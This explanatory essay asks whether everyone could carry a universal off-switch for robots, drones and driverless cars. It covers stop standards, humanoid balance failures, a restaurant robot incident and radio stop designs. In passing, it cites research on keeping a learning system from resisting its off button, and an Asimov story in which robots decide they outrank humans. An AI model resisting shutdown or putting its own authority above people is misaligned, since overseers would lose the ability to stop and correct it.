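# A universal off-switch for autonomous machines: could every person carry one, and should they?

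## What is a universal off-switch, and where does the idea come from?

A universal off-switch is a standard way for anyone to stop any autonomous machine, whoever owns it. An autonomous machine is a physical machine, such as a robot, a drone or a driverless car, that acts for a time without a person steering it. The switch could be a small device that everyone carries, or a signal that everyone knows, such as a spoken word or a picture shown to the machine's camera. No such switch appears to exist today.

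Suppose a household robot has pinned a visitor against a kitchen wall and keeps pushing. The visitor has never used that model and cannot find its power button. The owner is out, and a neighbour who hears the shouting and comes in knows no more about the robot than the visitor does. Or suppose the owner is in the kitchen and has told the robot to do it. In both cases, the people who most need the robot to stop have no control over it. A universal off-switch would let the visitor or the neighbour halt the robot at once.

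A universal off-switch has three defining features. Anyone may use it, including a child or a tourist with no training and no account with the manufacturer. It works on every make of machine, so a person who has learned to use it once can stop a robot she has never seen before. It also needs no consent from the owner, either in advance or at the moment of use. The stop button on a public escalator meets part of this definition, since any passenger may press it without asking the operator, but knowing where to find it doesn't help anyone stop a delivery robot.

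An emergency stop is a control that overrides a machine's other functions and halts it until someone resets it. A bystander is a person near a machine who neither owns nor operates it, such as a visitor or a neighbour. A false stop is a halt that someone triggers by mistake, as a prank or for gain when the machine posed no danger. For example, a teenager might freeze a delivery robot to take the parcel. The proposal would lead to some false stops, because a switch that works for a frightened visitor without any questions will also work for the teenager.

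### Malfunction and misuse

The switch has two dangers to meet, and they make different demands on its design.

When a machine malfunctions, nearly everyone, including its owner, wants it to stop. The owner and the manufacturer therefore have good reason to fit, test and maintain an off-switch. The difficulty is mostly technical, because the switch has to work when another part of the machine has failed. That is a reason to keep it separate from the software that controls the machine's movement. If the same program moves a robot's arm and checks for the stop signal, one crash can disable both functions.

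In a case of misuse, the machine works properly and the problem is the person giving it orders. That person can prepare by removing the receiver, taping over the microphone or buying an old model that never had a switch. A switch designed for misuse therefore has to resist tampering by an owner who has the machine at home and as much time as he wants. It also has to work from a distance, because a person held by a robot cannot reach a button on its back.

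A switch against malfunction and a switch against misuse differ most clearly in who should be able to restart the machine. After a malfunction, the owner is the natural person to check the robot and restart it. But an owner who has used the robot to attack someone should not be able to restart it, because if he can do so with a word, the halt gives his victim only a few seconds. A switch against misuse therefore needs a rule about who may end the halt, which a switch against malfunction can largely do without.

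Bystanders also find possible misuse harder to judge than a malfunction. A robot that repeatedly drives into a wall looks broken to anyone, but a visitor in the corridor may think a care robot is assaulting a confused patient when it is holding the patient still for a nurse to give an injection. Some false stops will come from well-meaning people who misread what they saw.

An off-switch's success against accidents is therefore weak evidence that it would work against deliberate misuse, and vice versa. A simple red button on the robot's body might prevent many accidents but do almost nothing for someone the owner is determined to harm.

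### Who holds the other kinds of switch

Most of the "kill switches" that engineers, companies and officials have discussed belong to a particular person, who in artificial intelligence research is usually the operator. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong wrote in a 2016 paper from Google DeepMind that "a human operator" may occasionally need to press "the big red button" to stop a system from continuing a harmful sequence of actions (quoted in TechRadar's *Don't panic*). They were trying to keep a learning system from coming to resist the button. They could assume that a well-meaning operator was present, but there is no such operator in the kitchen.

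A phone's owner can use a kill switch to make the phone useless if it is stolen. Scientific American's *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry* starts from that example and argues for a remote equivalent in weapons that an enemy might capture. Both switches protect the owner, but a universal off-switch would protect other people from the owner.

Companies, police forces and armies also control off-switches. In an older blog post, *Kill Switches and Remote Control*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier listed several that were then planned. OnStar, a connected-car service, was about to let the police shut off a driver's engine remotely. Buses were getting the same capability in case of hijacking, and the Pentagon wanted a kill switch on aircraft. Schneier described these plans as extending outside control over equipment that people had bought for themselves.

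A switch of this kind can stop a machine even when its owner is hostile, which an owner's switch by definition cannot, and it leaves the decision to people with some training. But it is slow, because the visitor against the wall must first reach a dispatcher, explain which machine is hurting her and wait while someone decides. And when the machine belongs to the police or the army, its owner also holds the switch, and the political argument for giving everyone a veto over armed machines starts from this case.

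### Where the idea comes from

Few people seem to have written about the proposal at any length, in essays or in fiction. Most of what exists is a rule from a short story, a line in a parliamentary annex, a half-serious post on an ideas website and some remarks by the head of a car company.

Isaac Asimov's 1942 short story *Runaround* introduced his Three Laws of Robotics. The Second Law requires a robot to obey orders from human beings unless they conflict with the First Law, which forbids it to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. Asimov wrote "human beings" rather than "owners", so the Second Law, taken literally, lets any stranger order any robot to stop without the owner's permission. It therefore already contains the whole idea of a universal off-switch. The exception for the First Law also guards against false stops. If a robot is dragging a child out of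 the path of a truck and a prankster shouts at it to halt, the robot carries on because the First Law outranks the order.

The Second Law also goes much further than an off-switch, because it covers every order. The same stranger could tell the robot to hand over its owner's shopping. Asimov took up this problem in a 1974 story. His fictional manufacturer has so far placed its robots off the Earth, mostly among scientists and engineers, and now wants to introduce them on Earth, where plenty of people will give foolish or malicious orders. If the robots are not to obey everyone, someone or something has to judge whose orders they should follow. The company builds robots that can learn to make that judgement themselves, and after long thought two of them conclude that they are the human beings who most deserve to be obeyed.

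None of this is evidence about real machines. In a recital, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) says the Three Laws are directed at designers, producers and operators because nobody can convert them into machine code. An off-switch avoids part of that difficulty, since a machine can halt on a signal without understanding what harm is or who is suffering it. But the First Law's exception requires that understanding, so a simple switch can't include the exception, and the robot saving the child would stop if the prankster told it to.

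A few people came close to the idea when thinking about armed robots. *Near-Term Risk*, a 2013 thread about killer robots and democracy on the discussion forum LessWrong, includes a scheme to let the public keep armed machines in check, but it relies on spreading weapons that are useful only in very large numbers, not on an off-switch. *Killer Robots and Theories of Truth*, a post on the same forum, quotes a rule that such robots should have built-in time limits and be "capable of being shut down remotely", but the rule doesn't specify who would shut them down.

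In February 2017, the European Parliament included kill switches for civilian robots in an official text asking the European Commission, which drafts EU law, to propose rules on robotics. Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, led the work. At the committee stage in January, AFP's *Robots need 'kill switches', warn Euro MPs* (2017) described a switch with which humans could shut down a robot "at the smallest sign of danger", and reported Delvaux's warning that robots might otherwise turn on their human masters. Robohub, a robotics news site, said the switches were for turning robots off in emergencies. The word "humans" in the AFP report could be read generously to mean anyone.

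The wording that the full Parliament adopted gives little support to that reading. In a model "licence for designers" near the end of the annex, members asked designers to build in "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)" consistent with "reasonable design objectives". "Obvious" suggests a control that a stranger could find, but "opt-out" fits a user who no longer wants to deal with the robot better than a passer-by who steps in to help someone else. The reference to design objectives would also let a manufacturer argue that a prominent switch would spoil the product. Members did not specify who may use the switch, from how far away, or whether different companies' switches should resemble each other. The Dutch technology site Tweakers reported at the time that the motion did not explain further how a kill switch would apply or on what conditions.

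Elsewhere in the resolution, members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider compensation funds for damage caused by robots. A registration number would let anyone interacting with a robot find out who pays into its fund and the limits of the fund's liability. A bystander could therefore learn where money might come from after an injury, but the resolution stated no way for the bystander to stop the robot beforehand.

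The draft deals with misuse through a companion "licence for users", which bars people from using a robot in any way that contravenes legal or ethical principles, and from modifying one to work as a weapon. These rules are sensible, but they bind only owners who are inclined to follow rules. In *EU to debate robot legal rights, mandatory "kill switches"*, the technology magazine New Atlas inferred from the draft that a court might find an owner negligent if a robot did harm and nobody had activated its kill switch. That reasoning makes sense only if the owner holds the switch, which is evidently how the magazine pictured it.

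The resolution passed by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions, according to EU Reporter's *#Robots and #ArtificialIntelligence* (2017), and Tweakers gives the same figures. A summary on the Parliament's own website, also titled *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, and there is no obvious explanation for the difference. The majority was large on either count, but the resolution created no duty to fit a switch, despite press talk of mandatory ones. EU Reporter described the accompanying code of conduct as voluntary, and the Commission could reject the recommendations if it gave reasons. The vote is fair evidence that European legislators wanted robots to have off-switches, but not that they wanted everybody to hold one.

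Something closer to a design appeared on Halfbakery, a website where people post inventions of varying seriousness. *Zigzag Moiré Emojis to Control Marauding Robots*, from about 2017, describes a way to stop a robot by holding up a picture. Manufacturers would add geometric patterns rarely seen in ordinary surroundings to the training data for the robot's vision system. A robot that saw the right pattern would lock onto it and jam. One reader thought a big red button would be more robust. The reply was that a button is hard to reach on a robot that is already marauding, especially an armed one, so the picture would serve as an additional failsafe.

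The scheme works at a distance and does not depend on the owner's cooperation at the moment of use. It is not universal, because each brand would have its own pattern, and the person holding up the picture would be an engineer with a lever-arch file, not an ordinary bystander. Commenters on the post also raised two objections that apply to many kinds of off-switch besides pictures. A robot whose program has crashed may carry on with whatever loop it is stuck in. And if a single signal can shut machines down, enemies who learn it can shut them all down.

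Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, came closest to the proposal among manufacturers when he spoke in 2022 about Optimus, the company's humanoid robot. Teslarati, a site that covers the company, quotes him as wanting a chip inside the robot that nobody could update over the air, so that the robot would stop on hearing "stop stop stop" if "anyone said that". Quartz places what appear to be the same remarks in an interview with Chris Anderson, the curator of the TED conferences, where Musk added that the robot would be slow enough to run away from and that a person could most likely overpower it. By October, the safeguard was a stop button that nobody could tamper with, according to an AFP report carried by The Vibes (2022).

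The visitor against the wall could shout a command even if she might not be able to reach a button. The chip would also keep a hacker, or Tesla itself, from deleting the command remotely, though it might not stop an owner who opened up the robot. These are plans Musk announced, and they cover only Tesla's robots. Someone who knew the command for an Optimus would not know whether it worked on another company's robot.

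## What should a machine do when it is told to stop?

Suppose the robot in the kitchen picks up the visitor's shout and freezes. If its arm locks in position, it may keep holding her against the wall. If its motors lose power instead, the arm may go slack and let her out, or the whole robot may topple onto her. A machine's safe state is the condition in which it does the least harm when halted. For an ordinary factory machine, the safe state is "off", and most existing rules assume this, but a universal off-switch would also have to work on machines for which "off" is dangerous.

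### How an emergency stop works

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the main international rules. *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) defines an emergency stop as a function that a person triggers with a single action to avert or reduce a danger. The usual control is a large red button.

An emergency stop must override other functions at all times and in every operating mode, so a packing robot may not finish its cycle first. The one limit is that the stop must not interfere with other protective functions, such as releasing a trapped person or putting out a fire. If the kitchen robot had a release function, a stop that froze the arm and disabled the release would break this rule.

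No start command works until someone resets the stop by hand. Most buttons do this by latching, which means they stay down until someone deliberately twists or pulls them out. Resetting must not restart the machine; that takes a separate action. This protects, for example, a mechanic who is still reaching into the machine when a colleague on the far side releases the button.

ISO requires a stop to be reset at the device that triggered it. This works well when the button is bolted to the machine, since whoever releases it can inspect the machine first. But a bystander who stopped a delivery robot with a switch in her pocket could then get on a train, taking the only means of resetting the robot with her. Letting the owner reset it instead would bring back the problem of an attacker restarting his own robot. A carried switch therefore needs a reset rule that the factory standard doesn't supply.

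ISO also requires designers to arrange the stop so that a person deciding whether to press it does not have to consider what will happen next, which suits untrained bystanders well. A worker who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a roller can hit the button without wondering whether a load overhead will drop, because the designer should already have dealt with that risk. Designers can do this for a machine that stands in one place and does one job, but it is much harder for a machine that might be anywhere when the signal arrives.

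ISO also requires that the stop create no additional hazards, and it exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. A law requiring an off-switch on every autonomous machine would lack that exemption unless its drafters included it.

### Three categories of stop

A companion standard on the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, sorts stops into three categories according to what happens to the power.

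A category 0 stop cuts the machine's power at once. The motor then coasts down unless a mechanical brake stops it, according to the drive manufacturer Lenze's *Stop-categories (EN 60204)*. This type of stop suits a conveyor belt, which soon stops without power.

In a category 1 stop, the motors bring the machine to rest under control before the power shuts off. This suits a robot arm swinging a car door, because the arm could overshoot if its motors lost power at full speed.

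In a category 2 stop, the machine slows to a halt under control and stays powered. In *Stop Categories*, the robot-arm maker Universal Robots says the arm stays on its planned path as it stops. An arm might stop this way while a worker loads a new part, then carry on from the same position.

Category 2 is meant for pauses. The sensor maker wenglor's *Stop Category* rules it out for shutdowns when there is danger, and a catalogue summary of ISO's emergency-stop standard lists only categories 0 and 1. This is probably because a motor that still has power can start moving again if its controller fails. The rule is based on the assumption that a machine is safer without electricity.

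That assumption doesn't always hold, even in factories. Leuze, another sensor maker, points out that a vertical axis without a brake can drop under its own weight after the compressed air is shut off. ISO notes that brakes and magnetic chucks, which grip a workpiece by magnetism, may have to keep working through an emergency stop.

### The same signal on different machines

A robot arm bolted to the floor is the easy case. It should stop, cut its power and hold its position with mechanical brakes. If it has pinned someone, it should also back away a little or let them move its joints by hand. ISO allows a stop to include reversing, but the designer must then ensure that backing away from one person doesn't crush another.

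A drone in flight has no brakes to hold it in place, so it falls if a stop signal cuts its motors. If we ignore air resistance, a 2 kg drone falling from 50 metres reaches the ground after about 3.2 seconds at √(2 × 9.81 × 50), or roughly 31 metres per second. Its energy on impact is 2 × 9.81 × 50, or about 980 joules, the same as a 10 kg sack dropped from 10 metres. Air resistance would lower the speed and energy, but the drone could still injure someone underneath.

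If the same drone is half a metre above the floor with its rotors tangled in a child's hair, it should lose power immediately. It would land at about 3 metres per second with a hundredth of the energy. A drone therefore needs at least two safe states, depending on its height. Higher up, it should hover and then descend slowly onto clear ground. It can't hover indefinitely because its battery will run out, and a fixed-wing drone can't hover at all.

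Speed matters in a similar way for a car. A driverless car at 100 km/h covers 27.8 metres a second. If it brakes at a steady 6 metres per second squared, it stops in about 64 metres (27.8² ÷ (2 × 6)) and 4.6 seconds. Each second of delay before the brakes engage adds 28 metres. The car ends up stationary in a motorway lane. A driver following at the same speed who needs 1.5 seconds to react will travel about 42 metres before braking. If she was following more closely than that and brakes no harder than the car did, she hits it.

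On a motorway, the safe place to stop is usually off the carriageway. The car should put on its hazard lights, slow down and pull onto the hard shoulder, braking hard only if someone is in front of it. In a side street, a car braking hard from 30 km/h stops in about 6 metres, so stopping on the spot is nearly always right, and certainly right if the owner has sent the car at a crowd.

A robot giving medical help may have no harmless way of stopping. If a robot is performing chest compressions on a man whose heart has stopped, a passer-by may think it is beating him. If she halts it, blood stops reaching his brain, and he may die unless someone nearby can take over at once. The problem is a little easier for a surgical robot holding a clamp on an artery, which can stop cutting and keep the clamp closed, just as a factory machine can stop moving while its magnetic chuck keeps holding the workpiece.

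These cases support the most serious safety objection to the proposal, that stopping a machine can itself kill someone. This objection rules out a switch that simply cuts the power. It is much weaker against a signal that sends each machine to its own safe state, since the drone can land and the car can pull over. But it still largely applies to the robot doing compressions, because any interruption is dangerous. That robot's best response to the signal may be to continue, say aloud what it is doing and ask a person to take over.

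But people with bad intentions would also want a machine that is allowed to ignore the signal. If owners could classify their own robots as medical, the exemption would soon cover robots that do no medical work. Regulators would have to decide which machines qualify and limit the exemption to the function that keeps the patient alive. The robot could continue compressions, but it should not be free to leave the patient.

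### Why a walking robot falls

Humanoid robots, the machines most like the one in the kitchen, are unusually hard to stop. A two-legged robot stays upright by constantly correcting its balance, so it falls when it loses power.

A fail-passive machine becomes safe when it loses power and stays safe without further energy or computation, but a walking robot needs both to stand still. Ding, Cui and two colleagues, all engineers at Siemens, call this problem the "fail-passive gap" in their August 2026 feasibility study, *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*.

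Researchers built a work cell measuring 3 metres by 1.5 metres around a Unitree G1, a commercially available humanoid, which picked up and put down a one-inch cube. A conveyor fenced off most of the cell. A light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone who steps through, ran across the open side. The curtain and an emergency stop button were connected to a safety controller, which sent the stop signal to the robot by radio. The robot was then supposed to come to a balanced standstill with its motors still on. It could not move again until an operator had cleared the cause and acknowledged the stop at a control panel.

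The engineers then compared this chain with an ordinary Siemens emergency stop, in which two heavy-duty switches called contactors cut the power. Adding up the failure rates of the ordinary system's parts gives 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, or one in about 136 million hours. The same kind of calculation works for the humanoid's button, curtain and controller, but not for the last link, where the robot's own balancing software replaces the contactors. Nobody has established how often that software fails, and it runs on a computer without a safety rating.

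Ding and colleagues planned 20 to 30 trials for each of several situations, including a person entering while the robot walks, but they report trials for only one, a lost connection. They broke the connection in four ways, three times each, and every time the robot reached a stable standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. That is encouraging, but twelve trials without a fall can't rule out a robot that falls one time in five, which is far from one failure in 136 million hours. They leave stopping distances at different speeds to a follow-up study and explicitly don't claim that the whole system is certifiable.

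The analysis of the walking motion may matter more than the trials. With both feet on the ground, the robot can slow down quickly. If the signal arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to put that foot down in the right place before it can stop. A conveyor belt can hardly stop too fast for the person caught in it, but stopping a walking robot faster is safer only up to a point, because too abrupt a stop can knock it over.

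The robot also has to stop before a person can reach it. The engineers put the worst-case response at about 1.1 seconds, nearly all of which is the time the robot takes to come to rest. Safety engineers assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second. At that speed, someone who crosses the light curtain covers about 1.8 metres before the robot stops, which is more than the width of the cell. This distance doesn't include any movement by the robot towards the person. Someone already within reach of its arms has no separation distance.

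Stopping a humanoid is harder when its balancing software has failed. An emergency-stop receiver kept separate from the movement software can still pick up the signal, but the faulty software has to carry it out. Ding and colleagues suggest restricting walking speed and treating a balance failure as a fall hazard that needs physical protection. They also mention a learned monitor that predicts when the robot is about to lose the ability to stop safely and intervenes before that happens. This would reduce the risk, but a probabilistic prediction isn't the sort of guarantee that certifiers can use.

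The balanced standstill also doesn't fit the existing categories well. The engineers tentatively liken it to category 1, but that depends on whether and when the power goes off. If the power stays on, the halt looks more like category 2, which is not supposed to be used in an emergency. One solution would be for the robot to stop, lower itself to the floor and then switch off. This would leave it in a passive safe state, but it would keep moving for some extra seconds close to whoever pressed the switch.

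### The missing standard

According to a proposal listed by BSI, the British standards body, existing standards don't cover self-balancing machines in industry. The standard for driverless trucks excludes them, the one for industrial robots doesn't address the risks of robots moving around, and the one for service robots doesn't address use in factories.

ISO is now writing a standard to fill that gap. By June 2026 it was at the committee-draft stage, when national standards bodies comment on the text and it can still change a good deal. The draft, ISO 25785-1 in the *Robotics* series, covers robots that could become unstable without power, however many legs or wheels they have. Carole Franklin, director of standards development at the Association for Advancing Automation, a US trade body, gave May 2028 as the target for publication, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다*. More than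 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part, and falls after a loss of power were a central concern.

Even when it is finished, this standard will apply only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It leaves out household robots, medical robots, road vehicles and anything that flies. A home robot would come under ISO 13482, the separate standard for service robots, which ISO is also revising. A universal off-switch would have to work even though bystanders don't know which committee was responsible for the machine in front of them.

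### The dancing robot in Cupertino

When people have to search for a robot's stop control, they may have to restrain it by hand in the meantime. In a video that spread in March 2026, a humanoid robot performing for diners at a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, danced too close to a table, hit it and sent chopsticks and sauces flying. Tangermann's *Robot Goes Berserk in California Restaurant* describes one worker holding the robot by the neck while looking through her phone, presumably for the controls in its app. It took three workers to restrain the robot, and they had to duck under its hands.

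The robot kept marching in place while they held it. Staff eventually deactivated it and it froze mid-move, according to KTVU's *Dancing robot won't stop routine at Cupertino hot pot restaurant*. Jacobs reports no injuries in *Watch this restaurant robot malfunction and scatter tableware during live performance*.

The restaurant, Haidilao, rejects the word "malfunction" in that headline. It told NBC News that the robot "was not malfunctioning or out of control", as ThePrint quotes it. The company said a guest had asked for the robot to come closer to the table than usual and the limited space affected its movement, an account that Fox Business' *Restaurant robot goes haywire, sends tableware flying* also carries. Employees added that somebody had ordered the high-energy dance by accident, according to ABC7's *Dancing robot restrained by staff at Cupertino restaurant after causing chaos* (2026).

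The two explanations fit together, and if they are right, the robot did exactly what it was told in a place where it shouldn't have been told to do it. Nobody was misusing it on purpose. The diners would have had good reason to press a stop button whether the fault lay in the software or in the choice of dance, but a design that reacted only to internal faults would have let the dance continue.

It is less clear whether the robot lacked a proper emergency stop. Viewers asked why it had no red button on its back. The American Bazaar says the robot was apparently an AgiBot X2 and may have had a kill switch that the staff did not know how to use. Either way, the staff, who worked with the robot, could not stop it with the single action that ISO expects of an emergency stop, and a diner would have had even less chance of stopping it.

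The case is good evidence for a control that is the same on every robot. It is much weaker evidence for giving that control to the public, since a button known to the three workers would probably have been enough. Cutting the power would not obviously have been better, because three people were holding on to a two-legged machine that might have fallen on one of them without power.

### What a common standard would have to specify

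A workable standard would have to separate the request from the response. The request would be the same everywhere and would mean "go to your safe state", but each class of machine would have its own rules for what that involves.

ISO already organises its machinery standards along these lines. General standards cover matters common to many machines, but a standard for a particular type of machine takes precedence where the two differ. The closest to a general standard for robots is ISO's *Robotics* working draft 25874, which covers safety requirements common to service and industrial robots. It too excludes medical devices. Cars and drones would need rules from other bodies, and all of these bodies would have to accept the same request.

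Besides the final position, the rules for each class would have to state how long the machine may take to reach it and which circumstances change it, such as a drone's height or the presence of a person under a robot's arm. They would also need a fallback for when the machine can't reach that position. A humanoid that can no longer balance will fall, so its designer should at least make it light and padded, and have it fold up instead of toppling at full length.

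The machine should also show that it has received the signal. To a passenger in the back seat, a car that takes twenty seconds to reach the hard shoulder looks the same as one that hasn't received the signal. She may press again, grab the wheel or open a door. If every machine used the same light or sound to confirm that a stop had begun, she would recognise it, and would know to get away by some other means if it didn't come.

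All this gives manufacturers a good deal of latitude, and a machine that is allowed to keep moving after a stop command can keep doing harm. The time limits should therefore be short, and a machine should be allowed to keep moving only where stopping on the spot would be more dangerous. A delivery robot on a pavement, for example, can stop where it is and does not need twenty seconds.

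## How could one signal reach every machine?

The common request, "go to your safe state", has to get from a frightened person to a machine that may be across the street, behind a wall or holding her by the arm. It could travel by touch, radio, sound, image or phone network. The radio figures in the table come from tests of working devices, and the other figures are rough estimates.

| Channel | Range | Delay once the person acts | What blocks it | Picks out one machine? | Who would struggle with it |
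|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button on the body | Arm's length | Almost none | The machine moving away | Yes | Small children and wheelchair users, if it is too high |
| Short-range radio device | 20 to 70 m | 0.01 to 0.3 s, plus any time to connect | Thick walls, interference, a flat battery | Only with an address or a distance check | People who can't press a small button, or who left it at home |
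| Spoken word or gesture | Perhaps 10 m in a street | 0.5 to 1 s | Noise for a word; darkness or a bad angle for a gesture | Poorly | People who can't speak, or can't raise an arm |
| Visual pattern | 3 to 10 m | Under 1 s | Darkness, glare, a camera facing away | Usually | Blind people, and anyone whose hands aren't free |
| Phone network | Anywhere with coverage | 10 s or more, mostly spent on the phone | Basements, outages | Yes, with the machine's number | Young children, people without a phone |

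### What each channel can do

A button on a machine's body stops only that machine, and it suits machines that stay put. *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (Bu, Bremers and colleagues, 2024), which describes a trial of two robotic rubbish barrels in New York plazas, calls a physical button "counter-intuitive" on a robot that moves around. A bystander might have to chase it. Few pedestrians could catch a robot travelling at 12 miles per hour, which Pennsylvania allows for delivery robots, according to *Co-designing Accessible Public Robots* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024).

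Radio reaches further and passes through many obstacles. Fabian, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Athena*, describe a handheld stop for a tracked rescue robot built at the Technical University of Darmstadt. The materials for the switch and its receiver cost about €83, and the system worked at about 20 metres with obstructions and over 70 metres without. The team toggled the switch a thousand times in each of five settings. The average delay at 12 metres was 8 milliseconds with a clear line of sight and 33 milliseconds through a building wall, where the slowest signal took 128 milliseconds. A long-range backup radio took about 250 milliseconds on its own.

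That switch and that robot already had a connection. *Design and Development of a Roaming Wireless Safety Emergency Stop* (Beuster, Cammin and colleagues, 2024) measured how long it takes to make a new one, using a portable stop that a worker can carry from one automated factory cell to the next. The researchers simulated distance by weakening the signal. Connecting took about half a second with a strong signal, but nearly 3 seconds on average, and 5.9 seconds at worst, with a signal barely good enough to connect. The visitor against the kitchen wall can't wait that long, so a universal switch should broadcast its request without connecting first, although this gives the machine less opportunity to check who sent it.

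The signal could be a spoken word, which people can give without carrying a device. People already talk to robots. Han and colleagues mention an earlier trial in which some people asked a robotic rubbish bin to leave. A four-year-old can shout "stop", and so can someone who can't use her hands. But the software has to pick the word out from traffic noise or screaming, and a person whose mouth is covered can't say it. A raised palm would help some of these people if the machine's camera is facing them.

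Printed patterns, such as the picture proposed on Halfbakery, depend on the camera too. Suppose a camera spreads 1,920 pixels across a 90-degree view and the software needs the pattern to be at least 20 pixels wide. At d metres, the view is 2d metres wide, so a 20 cm card works up to 1,920 × 0.2 ÷ (2 × 20), or 9.6 metres. The same pattern on a phone screen 7 cm wide works up to about 3.4 metres.

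Of these channels, only a phone network could stop a machine several streets away. But it is slow, because the user has to unlock the phone, open an app and identify the machine.

No single channel works for everyone, so machines would need to accept at least three: a radio signal, a spoken word and a button press on the machine itself. Each extra channel also adds a way to trigger a false stop, such as someone saying "stop" on television or a child leaning on the button.

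A machine keeps moving until the stop signal reaches it. If the signal takes half a second, a machine travelling at 2 metres per second covers 1 metre before it starts braking, and one travelling at Pennsylvania's speed limit covers 2.7 metres. At 2 metres per second, a machine would travel 26 centimetres before the slowest signal through the Darmstadt wall arrived, but nearly 12 metres with the slowest of Beuster's connections. With a good radio link, the person's reaction time is usually longer than the signal delay.

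### Stop command and run permission

In a stop-command design, the machine runs until it receives a signal to halt. When someone presses the switch, it sends a short message containing the request, an address and extra digits for detecting errors. The machine's receiver checks that the message is intact and meant for that machine, then triggers the stop circuit, which puts the machine in its safe state.

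With run permission, a machine runs only while it keeps receiving a signal. A transmitter sends a "carry on" message many times a second, and each message restarts a countdown in the machine. Pressing the switch stops the messages, so the countdown reaches zero and the machine halts.

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) includes both designs in its standard for wireless controls, *Safety of machinery* (IEC 62745, 2017). The standard defines an "active stop" as one caused by a stop signal and a "passive stop" as one caused by the absence of a valid signal.

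If a wall, a flat battery or a jammer prevents a stop command from reaching a machine, the machine keeps running and gives no confirming light or sound. If the machine instead needs a signal permitting it to run, the same failures halt it even when it is doing no harm. One jammer in a shopping street could therefore prevent people from stopping a dangerous robot under the first design, or halt every robot in the street under the second.

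Run permission can also fail without a jammer, because radio links often lose messages. According to *Reliable Low Latency Wireless Communication Enabling Industrial Mobile Control and Safety Applications* (2018), factory countdowns are typically under 30 milliseconds, and under 10 for some uses, and losing any safety message would stop the machine.

A longer countdown prevents most of these halts. Suppose a transmitter sends 20 messages a second, or 72,000 an hour, and one in ten gets lost at random. If a single loss halts the machine, it halts about 7,200 times an hour. If it takes six losses in a row, or 300 milliseconds of silence, the rate falls to about 0.06 an hour (72,000 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9), or about one false stop every 15 hours. Real losses come in bursts, for example when a robot goes behind a lorry, so the true rate would be higher. The longer countdown also lets a machine moving at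 2 metres per second travel another 60 centimetres before it reacts.

The Darmstadt robot uses the 300-millisecond countdown. It further reduces false stops by sending the same state over three kinds of radio link, any one of which can keep the robot running.

Ding and colleagues were in effect testing a run permission when they cut the humanoid's connection, but they left it to a later study to measure how often the robot would halt needlessly. That rate matters a great deal to people who have to share a pavement with stalled robots.

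Permission to run can also take the form of a licence that expires, say, every 24 hours. This would help with a recall, since a manufacturer or regulator could stop renewing the licences of a faulty model, but it would be too slow to help someone a robot is hurting now.

### Why a machine needs a watchdog

The countdown in a run permission is called a watchdog timer. Bu and colleagues found out why a moving robot needs one while using robotic rubbish barrels that looked autonomous but were steered over Wi-Fi by hidden researchers with game controllers. The motors were idle by default. An operator had to hold down a button to drive, and releasing it was supposed to stop the robot at once.

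In early tests, a robot could go out of range just before the stop message arrived. The board that controlled its motors then kept executing the last message it had received, so the robot kept driving. The researchers couldn't fix this in software because no message could get through, so they put a watchdog on the motor board that shut the motors down after one second without a signal. From then on, the system had to keep sending messages even when the command was "speed zero".

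The watchdog timer belongs on the motor board, where a crash of the main computer can't disable it. A one-second timeout is long for a crowded pavement, because a robot moving at 2 metres per second would travel 2 metres before the motors cut out.

The barrels depended on a radio link for steering, so a break in contact was at least noticeable. An autonomous machine needs no outside signal to keep going, so if its stop receiver fails, the machine will keep working normally and nobody will find out until someone presses a switch.

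### Whose permission?

In an older system, several people could hold switches for several robots. García, Barber and Salichs built it in 2014 for Maggie, a research robot in Madrid, and describe it in *Design and Development of a Wireless Emergency Start and Stop System*. It replaced an infrared remote that often worked only when the user pointed it at the robot.

Each robot runs its own radio network with its own identification number, and each switch stores the number of the robot it controls. A network can have up to ten switches, each with its own address. The robot repeatedly sends a message to all of them, and they reply after different delays so that their replies don't collide. If fewer switches reply than in the previous round, the robot stops. A message and its confirmation took 14 milliseconds on average, and the system worked at about 25 metres without a direct line of sight.

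This design is sound for a laboratory but would fail in a railway station. If switches replied one after another at 14 milliseconds each, ten would take 0.14 seconds and a thousand would take 14 seconds. A switch can also control only one robot at a time. Because the robot halts when it loses contact with a switch, every pedestrian who carried one out of range would stop it.

Letting a robot run as long as it receives a signal from any one switch would avoid those halts, but it would make the switch useless, because a passer-by's switch would keep the robot going after the visitor pressed hers.

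Run permission could come from the building, since it can't come from the bystanders. A transmitter in the station hall could keep every robot there running, and anyone could stop them by switching it off with a button on the wall. Some warehouses already have something similar. Modern Materials Handling describes a system in which opening a door sends a stop command to the mobile robots inside. No radio link can guarantee the article's claim that the command will "always be sent and received successfully", but the equipment also monitors whether each unit is still in contact.

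On a street or in a home, the best design probably combines the two. Bystanders would send a stop command, and the run permission would operate inside the machine, as a constant signal from the stop receiver to the motor controller confirming that the receiver worked. A receiver that had failed, or that a careless repairer had left unplugged, would then halt the machine before anyone needed to stop it. An owner who wanted to defeat the system could still fake the internal signal. Jamming would also remain a problem, because a working receiver may be unable to pick up a stop command through the noise. The receiver could treat heavy interference as a reason to slow the machine down, which would limit the harm without stopping every machine on the street.

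### Which machine should stop?

A broadcast stop signal can easily halt every machine in range, but it is hard to stop just one that way. *AutoRally An open platform for aggressive autonomous driving* (2018) describes small self-driving research vehicles with a stop box that halts every vehicle in radio range with one press. In *Radio Safety Stop System*, the equipment maker Conductix advertises the ability to stop an unlimited number of automated factory vehicles at once. In a factory, one company owns the vehicles and can restart them together.

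Stopping every robot in a public place could hurt bystanders. Han and colleagues recount how a delivery robot stopped on a curb cut, the small ramp between road and pavement, and blocked a wheelchair user trying to cross. A switch that froze every robot nearby could block several people in the same way. A robot's safe state would therefore have to include staying clear of ramps and doorways.

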